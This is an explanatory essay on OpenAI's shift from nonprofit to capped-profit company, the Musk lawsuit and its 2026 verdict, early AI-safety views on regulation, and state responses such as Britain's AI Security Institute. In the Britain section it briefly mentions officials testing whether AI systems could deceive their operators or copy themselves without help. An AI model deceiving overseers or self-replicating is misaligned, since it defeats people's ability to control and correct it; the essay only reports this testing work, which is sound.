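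The founders' released emails do not explain why the merger did not happen. The larger dispute about OpenAI's structure probably prevented it, because a nonprofit has no shares to offer in a merger and OpenAI did not have the cash to buy a chip maker. In September, Sutskever and Brockman worried that any purchase would go through Tesla. By March 2018, they were waiting to test the Cerebras chip as prospective customers.

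The larger dispute began on 11 August 2017, when OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. That night Musk wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The next step was to create a for-profit company, and the founders spent six weeks arguing about who would control it.

Musk wanted to own 50% to 60% of the shares and be chief executive. According to OpenAI, his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on 15 September. It was a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but requires its directors to also consider a stated public purpose.

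Musk had described its board in an email two days earlier. He could appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected this to change quickly as investors and independent directors joined. On a board of 16, his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's appointees could therefore have blocked newcomers and preserved his majority for as long as he wanted.

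Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms. On 20 September they told him that the terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though he said he did not want it. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they answered that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual". DeepMind's founders had the same kind of leverage over Google and never gained independence through it.

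In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. So the two people running OpenAI day to day had doubts about giving either co-chair control of AGI. Musk ended the talks nine minutes after the email.

OpenAI has since added that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI. These are a defendant's recollections, but Musk's written terms were enough to justify the others' fear.

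### Donations, digital tokens or Tesla

The founders went back to the nonprofit almost at once. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic" about it. According to OpenAI, Musk then wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever to stay for a set period, and an agreement not to recruit one another's staff. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted these terms. They decided to see how much they could raise in donations first, and in 2018 OpenAI received just under $50 million.

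As Brockman had told Musk that January, people who believed in AGI were willing to donate but far more willing to invest. A donor who gave OpenAI $10 million would get no money back even if it built AGI, while an investor who put in the same amount would own part of what might become the most valuable company in the world. The more firmly people believed that AGI was coming, the more they would want to buy shares rather than donate.

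OpenAI says it also considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, in which a for-profit subsidiary would sell digital tokens that buyers hoped to use or resell. Zilis described the plan as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so the tokens might have entitled buyers to processing power later. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about unintended effects. Ten days later Musk refused to support the sale, predicting a "massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved. Brockman replied that the others had been coming to the same view.

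OpenAI says Musk agreed to the sale in mid-January, but the released emails do not show whether he did. On the 21st, he replied only "Absolutely" to a message from Altman about consulting the staff.

Musk's preferred alternative was Tesla, which he had been proposing since the autumn. According to OpenAI, he offered it an immediate budget of $1 billion, rising exponentially. In a January 2018 email, Karpathy argued that OpenAI would help Tesla build a fully self-driving car in two or three years, Tesla would sell a lot of cars, and the profits would pay for AI research. He called Tesla OpenAI's potential "cash cow". Musk forwarded the email and commented that Karpathy was "exactly right".

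OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had objected in September that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. Brockman wrote in November that they would have preferred a benefit corporation "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla". Musk left the board in February 2018, telling the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, the only organisation he thought could raise enough money.

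### How the capped-profit company worked

By March 2018 Altman had a new idea for four or five large companies to invest in OpenAI, with each company's return capped at 50 times its investment. Zilis told Musk that the companies seemed willing "just for access reasons", presumably meaning access to OpenAI's technology. A year later OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, its capped-profit company. Reid Hoffman and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures were among its first investors, and the draft announcement capped returns for their round at 100 times their investment.

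Suppose that an investor put in $10 million. The most she could ever receive was $1 billion.

- If her share of the profits came to $300 million, she would keep all of it, exactly as in an ordinary company. She would have made 30 times her money, and the cap would have produced nothing for the nonprofit.
- If her share came to $5 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

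The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that almost no company ever has. Altman told Musk that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit". That is a fair description insofar as the investment was unlikely to pay off, but an odd one given that it could return a hundred times the money put in.

The overall limit was also very high. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's lawsuit, wrote in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the company could pay out "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in what was left. That is more than 12 times Alphabet's profit for 2016. Musk's side called the cap illusory. The founders could reply that they had designed it for a world in which OpenAI built AGI and profits might far exceed $250 billion. The cap would matter a great deal in that case, but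 with more ordinary profits OpenAI LP would pay its investors like a normal company.

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and directors with a stake could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost money. These rules went further than anything DeepMind got from Google, but they still relied on a small private board to enforce the mission. OpenAI also moved its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the LP, so the directors would later have to restrain a business that employed everyone who did the work.

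### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft had been selling OpenAI compute at a deep discount since 2016, under an agreement that either side could end at any time. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

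Microsoft still agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion, about seven and a half times the $133.2 million in donations that OpenAI (2025) reports for 2016 to 2020. Microsoft would also build a supercomputer for OpenAI and become its only supplier of cloud computing. In return, it got the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. OpenAI's remaining leaders accepted these terms, although Musk had refused in 2016 even to promote Microsoft's products.

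Microsoft's later investments had lower caps relative to the money it put in, as OpenAI had predicted when it announced the structure.

| Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, July 2019 | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion, March 2021 | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion, January 2023 | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

The last cap was a weak one, since a limit that rises by 20% a year doubles in about four years.

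### Did the founders need the money or want it?

OpenAI's lawyers argued at the 2026 trial that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk said that Altman "stole a charity", and Altman took the stand to dispute the accusation (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

OpenAI's need for capital was real. Sutskever explained it in June and July 2017, before the founders began bargaining over shares. The strongest evidence comes from Musk, who wrote in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. By then he had left the board and had nothing to gain from a for-profit OpenAI.

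But OpenAI's mission required billions only if OpenAI had to be a leading lab. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. The charter also required OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge, and the founders needed outside capital to do that. They did not need it immediately, though. Brockman had thought in late 2017 that extra money would not speed up the work, and in December 2018 Altman expected to have enough for about two years of aggressive growth. That estimate may have included money from the first investors, whom Altman had been trying to recruit since the spring.

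The evidence that the founders wanted to get rich comes mainly from Brockman's journal. In September 2017, during the negotiations with Musk, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November 2017 he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates the first entry to August 2018, but the judge's date of September 2017 makes more sense, because Brockman was writing about how to "get out from Elon" and Musk had left the board by February 2018.

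Brockman got the wealth he had wanted. He testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), and that he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). His wealth does not prove that he restructured OpenAI to get rich, since nobody in 2017 could have counted on the stake being worth so much. His journal is better evidence of his motives because he wrote it for himself at the time.

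It also complicates OpenAI's explanation for turning Musk down. OpenAI says that giving him unilateral control would have been contrary to the mission, and the email of 20 September supports this. But in private, Brockman objected that Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Under the compromise that Zilis had sketched in August, Brockman and Sutskever would each have received slightly more than a tenth of Musk's stake, or roughly 5% to 6% of the company if Musk took 50% to 60%. They partly admitted this financial motive to Musk in the 20 September email, writing that they had let the idea of a financial return "drive our decisions" and had neglected the question of control as a result. Their willingness to tell this to the man offering them shares suggests that they did not care only about money.

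Altman's motives are less clear. He told Musk in 2022 that he had never owned equity in OpenAI, so personal profit is a weaker explanation for him than for Brockman. According to Brockman's notes of a conversation on 6 November 2017, Altman said that he cared most about the best output, and that if Brockman and Sutskever would not be happy in the nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp". He had a practical reason to keep them happy, since OpenAI could hardly have continued without them. He also became chief executive of the new company, the title he had wanted in 2017.

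The Tesla offer is the best test of the two accounts. If OpenAI had needed only capital, Tesla's $1 billion would have solved its immediate problem more than a year before Microsoft invested the same amount. The founders refused because they wanted to keep control of the lab. They had respectable reasons, including a well-founded fear of giving control to Musk.

The need for capital best explains why OpenAI turned to investors. No known donor was willing to give $10 billion, and the founders had not pursued the government project that Brockman once listed as a later stage. Control and personal gain better explain which investors they accepted and on what terms. The prospect of shares probably also made the founders give up on donations sooner, since Brockman and Sutskever already preferred a for-profit company in November 2017.

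### What the 2026 verdict decided

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. He dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, as Mealey's reported in *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (2026). His two remaining claims were that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

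The trust claim had a three-year time limit, so it failed if Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged conduct by August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and the draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He argued that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023, and the judge had found no evidence that Altman told him the size of the profit cap or that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved. The jury evidently thought he had known enough, so the verdict is modest evidence that OpenAI did not hide the general direction of its restructuring from him.

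The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken one, or whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. Gonzalez Rogers had called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" in an earlier ruling, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She later wrote that Brockman's notes could be read as showing an intention to deceive Musk, but at that stage the law required her to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that jurors also never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders break the trust, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff.

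No one asked the court whether a private organisation should have been building AGI at all. Dorothy Lund, a professor at Columbia Law School, raised the issue in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), noting that for-profit companies, not "some government-led initiative", were developing such an important technology. Musk asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman and to send as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, which is also private.

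Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because his deadline to sue was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

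## Did people worried about AI risk avoid the state by choice?

The founders of the labs were a small part of the group that feared advanced AI. The rest included researchers at the Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley institutes, the staff of Open Philanthropy, and a growing number of students and volunteers. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Several leading members wrote in 2016 and 2017 about what they wanted from governments, which was usually very little for the time being.

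### The case for waiting

In May 2016, ten months before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation would make these risks a major priority. He saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. But he wrote that regulating AI at that point "would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive". He reasoned that the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did a lot of good, so rules would slow their development for little benefit and might drive research underground or abroad.

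He was also wary of paying people to study how AI might be misused. He thought they would want attention for their subject, and that this attention could lead to bad regulation and turn AI researchers who disliked regulation against any discussion of risk. He did want to fund institutions that would study when governments should intervene, even if they ended up "simply making the case against such things for the foreseeable future".

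Karnofsky called premature regulation "already a live risk", but he overestimated that risk, at least for AGI. Five months later the White House decided that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy, and no government made a rule about AGI in the next two years. He also knew the opposite argument, since he had read a draft of Altman's 2015 proposal for a regulator.

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Bostrom's institute, described a "wide consensus in the community" that, apart from a few safe recommendations, nobody should propose concrete policies yet. He listed questions that he thought nobody could answer, such as whether developers should be strictly liable for AI accidents, whether governments should spend more on AI research, and whether "we want a national AI lab". His main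 argument was that policies are hard to reverse. People who have just lobbied for a law will struggle to get the opposite law passed, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop.

This is one man's impression, but he was well placed to form it. He had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year, and he showed drafts to a dozen people, including Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Miles Brundage. His endnotes include several of their objections, but none to the claim of a consensus.

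Brundage gave similar advice to a wider audience in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, published the guide in 2017 and has since updated parts of it. Brundage recommended research over advocacy because there were so few good proposals to advocate. He expected it would "likely be years" before putting long-term policy into practice became especially important.

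All three men wrote after OpenAI's launch in December 2015, so their advice cannot explain why its founders chose a private lab, though it helps explain why so few people later pressed governments for an alternative.

Private labs are also hard to reverse, which weakens the argument for waiting. By 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI were hiring the leading researchers, raising money and determining how fast the field moved, and each year it became harder for a government to start a rival or take control. Yet hardly anyone in this circle advised waiting before helping a lab. Open Philanthropy thought regulation could wait, but it treated a 10% chance of transformative AI as a reason to get close to OpenAI quickly. A grant is arguably easier to reverse than a law, because a foundation can decline to renew it while a law stays in force, but the foundation cannot undo the growth it has already funded.

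Waiting also made much more sense for some policies than for others. Flynn was right that nobody knew whether strict liability would help. But Altman's suggestion that companies periodically show a regulator what their systems could do could have reduced uncertainty, and would have been useful under almost any later strategy.

### Arms races and distrust of governments

Fear of an arms race was the most common objection. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, explained the danger much as Scott Alexander had in his criticism of OpenAI. A developer that needs six more months to build and test its controls can delay without losing its lead only if its rivals are far behind. Bostrom added that having more rivals makes it more likely that at least one will skip the controls.

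Bostrom was writing about labs that publish their research, but his reasoning applies equally to governments. A state convinced that AGI would decide the balance of power might start a crash programme, and other states might follow. Brundage warned his readers that they could cause this themselves if they told people that machine intelligence would give a country an advantage over its rivals but said too little about cooperation. Altman reportedly made just such a pitch to American intelligence officials in the same year.

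Some people also doubted that officials would handle AGI well. A paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in the effective altruism movement, suggested that governments might "botch the process by not realizing the risks at hand", or use AI for totalitarian purposes. But the paper also said governments were reasonably likely to end up controlling AI development, or at least working closely with Google. In June 2018, the investor Ian Hogarth similarly predicted in *AI Nationalism* that machine learning would destabilise economies and armies until governments were forced to act, and that the resulting arms race might bring AGI sooner.

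These forecasts undercut the case for keeping quiet. If states were going to get involved anyway, silence would only leave the people who had thought longest about catastrophe with no plan to offer when officials began to act.

Bostrom wrote that it was "not entirely clear" whether government control of AGI would be good or bad, and that the answer might depend on who would have AGI otherwise. He allowed that someone might reasonably prefer existing governments, elites and ordinary people to whichever company happened to succeed. He also pointed out that a lab makes nationalisation more likely by being open about what its systems can do, because officials can see when and where to step in, but less likely by publishing its code, because the technology spreads and leaves less to seize. The people he thanked for comments and discussion included the three founders of DeepMind, a likely target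 for nationalisation.

Bostrom's work with Flynn and the political scientist Allan Dafoe is even harder to read as hostile to the state. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change the policies that people already favour, whatever their politics. For instance, anyone who cares about international cooperation should care about it more, because superintelligent AI might invent a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity. They thought that stopping such a weapon could take "extreme and novel forms of global agreement, surveillance, restraint, and cooperation", and they urged scholars and philanthropists to study the possibility of world government. That is far more public power than Altman's regulator would have had. But they proposed no concrete policies that a government could enact,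 leaving those to further work.

### The requests they were ready to make

In an endnote, Flynn did name a few things he thought governments could safely do. They could pay for safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He also tentatively suggested that they fund joint research projects, based in fairly neutral countries and open to any state that wanted to join.

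Flynn's fourth suggestion is close to a CERN for AI, though he did not say whether the projects should try to build AGI. Brundage objected, in a comment that Flynn printed underneath, that big new projects might leak information and politicize AI more than was desirable. One alternative was for governments to give money and computer hardware to existing developers that agreed to inspections. Altman had asked for something similar in 2015, when he wanted public money to go to groups that followed the rules.

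Brundage's version needed no treaty or new laboratory, and it would have let inspectors into the places where the work was already happening. But it would also have left AGI with whoever was already building it, which in 2017 meant mainly private labs. The labs had become the starting point even for a discussion about what to ask of governments.

### The people who went into government

People could work in government while waiting to propose policies. Flynn told readers to find positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act quickly once the right policies became clear. Brundage suggested the White House science office, congressional committees and IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

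IARPA already had a director from their circle, Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and ran the agency from 2015 to 2018. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington, which studies AI and other technologies for policymakers. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $55 million, nearly twice as much as it had given OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to spend heavily on advising the state, but the grant came just over three years after OpenAI's launch, and a university centre can only advise.

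Others in the field also wanted more people to work on AI policy. At a conference in Boston, Dafoe (2017) called for urgent research on strategy and for people who could "design and enact effective global AI policy". 80,000 Hours' later article *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* argued that a significant number of people should prepare for careers in the subject. The charity's staff had consulted three senior American officials, three other federal employees and three congressional staffers, among others.

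They did not object to public money either. The European Research Council helped fund both of Bostrom's papers on AI policy. Oxford's submission to the REF, Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, cited the institute's work on AI policy as research with an impact outside academia.

The field was also short of people. Flynn wrote that very few people were working full-time on AI strategy. He had joined the institute about two years earlier on a three-week contract as an office manager, and by 2017 he was managing its strategy programme. A field this short of people could not have run much of a lobbying campaign, whatever its members thought of regulation. Money was less of a constraint, at least for Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 had more funds than staff time to spend them. Its leaders could have started building a lobby in Washington before 2019 if they had wanted one.

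### What sociologists and critics say

The fullest academic study of the AI safety field is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024), published in the journal *First Monday*. It examined online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Members of this community recruit newcomers, produce the research the newcomers read, and then spread out into companies, universities and policy organisations.

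They open with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student club, looks for a career that reduces the risks of AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company. They say many real people have taken a similar path. If so, it helps explain how working at a lab came to seem a normal response to fearing what labs might build. 80,000 Hours' guide fits the pattern, since its short list of places for long-term policy research includes DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI.

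But this kind of study is much better at showing how a belief spreads than why a particular person made a decision. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community sustains itself, and much of the growth they describe came with money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022. They deliberately did not examine the rival "AI ethics" community in depth. A comparison might have shown whether people who worried about the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, were quicker to ask for laws. Altman and Musk also did not come through this pipeline, since they were rich and well connected before most of it existed.

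Ahmed has since gone further. The podcast Computer Says Maybe summarised her view as that AI safety keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of it is rooted in American hostility to China. The labs' history gives this some support, since Musk gave China's AI plan as a possible reason for OpenAI to change course in July 2017. Her view fits the policy researchers of those years much less well. Flynn and Brundage both warned against arms races, and Flynn wanted to recruit people who spoke Mandarin and knew China's AI researchers. According to UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed has also begun an interview study, which may provide better evidence of people's motives.

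The field's response to the 2024 study was muted. When someone posted it on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, one commenter had trouble finding its main point, and the short discussion was mostly about formatting. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) engages with the study more seriously. It accepts that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy, and proposes a code of documentation and disclosure so that outsiders can check the group's claims.

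Other critics emphasise money. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the issue of First Monday in which the study appeared. They argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. They did not test this editorial argument, but it is plausible for AI safety, where a handful of donors paid for most of the work. Donors could have discouraged proposals without censoring anyone, since Karnofsky had published his doubts about regulation and anyone hoping for a grant from Open Philanthropy could read them. However, no one is known to have dropped a proposal for that reason, and Open Philanthropy later paid for Matheny's centre.

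The journalist Karen Hao put more weight on the culture of the labs. For *Empire of AI* (2025), she interviewed many current and former OpenAI staff, among others, and used internal documents. She compares the AI companies to colonial empires, which justified taking other people's resources and labour by claiming a civilising mission. In her account, those who feared AGI and those who longed for it shared a belief that it was coming and that the right people had to build it first. The founders' emails largely support this, starting with Altman's first proposal to Musk. Hao's interviews are good evidence of how OpenAI's staff thought and behaved, but weaker evidence about people who never joined a lab, including the researchers who were waiting for better policies.

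Some members of the field now accept much of this criticism. When asked about the movement's mistakes, some of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) mentioned being too insular, supporting the leading AGI companies and ignoring policy as a route to safety. Others thought campaigning for a pause in AI development had been a mistake, so they did not all want more political pressure. The interviewer did not claim the sample was representative, and the experts were looking back after ChatGPT had made the labs' power obvious.

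Hardly any of the papers from 2016 and 2017 treat the public as a possible ally. A more recent article, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, argues that a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. Bostrom had noted in 2017 that some technocrats feared a repeat of Europe's debate over genetically modified crops, in which they believed public involvement had held up useful technology. He also gave the democratic reply, that the stakes were too high to leave the decisions to programmers, executives and officials. But the movement was still telling its own members to wait, so it had nothing to ask the public to support.

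## What do the cases where public bodies did act show?

Some governments did take an interest in AI. China and Canada adopted national strategies in 2017, several governments put money into AI in 2017 and 2018, and since 2023 a few have tested the most advanced systems themselves. But of the governments below, only Britain acted mainly because it feared losing control of AGI.

| Case | What moved the state | What it provided | Which request it met |
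|---|---|---|---|
| China's plan, 2017 | Growth, competition and national security | Research projects and help for companies | AI research, with a promise of regulation |
| Canada's strategy, 2017 | Keeping its researchers and building an industry | C$125 million over five years | AI research |
| European Commission's programme, 2018 | Competition with America and China | €1.5 billion over three years | AI research |
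| UK institute, 2023 | ChatGPT and warnings from the heads of labs | £66 million a year for testing and research | Safety research, and a voluntary form of oversight |
| US public computing, from 2024 | Scientific leadership and access for universities | Computer time | AI research |
| White House accord, 2026 | A run of safety failures | A list of voluntary commitments | A voluntary substitute for regulation |
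| Possible US stake in OpenAI, 2026 | An offer from OpenAI | Nothing yet | None |

### Research money in 2017 and 2018

China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls AI "a new engine of economic development" and a new focus of international competition. The State Council wanted China's core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, by 2030, and wanted AI to strengthen national defence and help keep society stable. In 2016, officials had similarly hoped to "cultivate new momentum for economic development", according to CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*.

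News of the 2017 plan had prompted Brockman's email about a "Government project". Yet the drafters expected companies to do much of the work. Under "Market-Dominant", one of the plan's basic principles, companies would choose their technical approach and lead on product standards, while the government handled planning, security and regulation. Officials would use existing public funds to attract private money. Plenty was available, as investors were already busy meeting chatbot start-ups, according to DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017).

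The state did keep considerable control. The drafters praised the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings" and wanted the armed forces to benefit from civilian research.

The plan did address safety. It called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and aimed to have the means to assess and control its risks by 2025. Its focus was on jobs in the near term and "social ethics" in the longer term. It also proposed international work on "robot alienation", which could mean machines escaping human control, though that passage does not explain the phrase. On paper this went further towards regulation than the White House had in 2016, but fear of catastrophe was at most a minor motive.

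Canada's government announced its AI strategy in the March 2017 budget. It gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a research organisation that had supported work on neural networks when few others would. The money paid for research posts and for institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The main aim was to attract and keep leading academics, whom American companies were hiring away. CIFAR also planned to study the economic, ethical and legal effects of AI. However, catastrophic risk was not one of the strategy's stated reasons, although Yoshua Bengio, who led the Montreal institute, had signed the Puerto Rico letter.

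Canada's funding was worth about US$94 million. OpenAI spent $91 million in its first three years, so a medium-sized country could have afforded a similar lab. Canada instead divided the money among many professors because its researchers had asked for that. In Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton and several colleagues had lobbied for an institute and received money from the federal government, the province of Ontario and dozens of companies. They had a definite proposal, well-known scientists and an economic argument that officials already believed. Altman and Musk never took a proposal like that to Washington. Canada is therefore good evidence that a specific request could succeed quickly, though it would have been much harder to persuade officials to support a request to control AGI.

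In April 2018, the same week that European scientists called for the ELLIS institute, the European Commission promised €1.5 billion for AI over three years. It wanted Europe to keep up with its competitors, prepare for changes in the job market and settle the legal and ethical questions. Most of the money went through ordinary research programmes, not to the central laboratories that ELLIS and CLAIRE proposed. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a new plan for very large AI data centres to CERN. The centres would be public-private partnerships where companies would train models alongside scientists.

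### Britain's safety institute

In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met at Downing Street with Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic. Sunak remembered them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. In November he announced the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to the Downing Street meeting.

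Michelle Donelan, the UK technology minister, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). She also quoted I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously. Officials listed loss of control among their four priorities for testing, and wanted to know whether a system could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or be used to create more powerful systems.

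Unlike in 2015, the heads of the leading labs were now warning a government in person, and ordinary people could see what AI could do. The second change probably mattered more, because Musk had very likely warned Obama in person in 2015, and nothing is known to have come of it. In China, as in Britain, a private lab's success helped prompt the state to act. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later used the same Sputnik comparison for China's reaction to DeepMind's AlphaGo. But China responded mainly by trying to catch up, while Britain responded mainly by testing for danger.

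By 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million (about $88 million) a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its yearly budget was roughly 50 times what Farquhar counted for the whole field in 2014. Its American counterpart expected about $10 million in 2026.

Below senior level, the institute could pay up to £145,000, or about $195,000. Before adjusting for inflation, that is only a little more than OpenAI first offered its founding researchers in 2015. Many of the institute's staff had turned down pay packages worth millions. A public body can therefore hire good people at public-sector rates if they believe in the work. But several of the institute's leaders had trained at the labs it was now testing. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had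 worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A government setting up such a body in 2015 would have had far fewer people to choose from.

Through the institute, the UK government has also offered outside researchers grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing from Amazon to work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. This is close to what the 2015 letter's signatories wanted, and it is a clear counterexample to the idea that states fund AI research only for economic reasons.

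The institute's power over companies is much weaker. According to its founding paper, it "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for any decision to release a system. It has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model in April 2026. But the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models.

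Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute relies on companies' goodwill because no law compels them to share their models. That September the White House interrupted the institute's main work by asking American labs to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that British ministers were then preparing to push for international regulation.

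Britain has since given the institute more money but no power to compel companies. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million. On 30 November the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan to seek a G20 agreement on keeping AI under human control. He asked the companies to be open about risks and to work with the institute.

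In September, more than 70 members of Parliament asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government told them that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). So even a government that openly fears loss of control expects private labs to build the technology.

### Computers, auditors and shares in Washington

The United States has the world's richest public science agencies, and in AI they have mostly bought computing power for researchers. In January 2023 an official task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national research resource that would give academics access to large computers and datasets. A year later the National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot, partly with computing power donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The pilot was a response to the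 gap between universities and companies that Sutskever had noticed in 2017.

In November 2025 President Donald Trump started the more ambitious Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data with AI. In his order, Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, as Altman had compared his own plan in 2015. But the mission's purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research, and the department soon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. The government thus became a customer and partner of labs it might once have competed with. Britain has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. The Treasury is putting £100 million into a public laboratory for detecting biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

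American oversight has depended heavily on who is president. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies training the largest models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. The order was close to the first request in Altman's 2015 blog post. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his administration later developed its own system, in which officials may get access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The White House does not plan to publish the rules. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* quotes Altman as saying the review was voluntary, "But we of course did it." He also said he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after he testified in 2023, but it had not.

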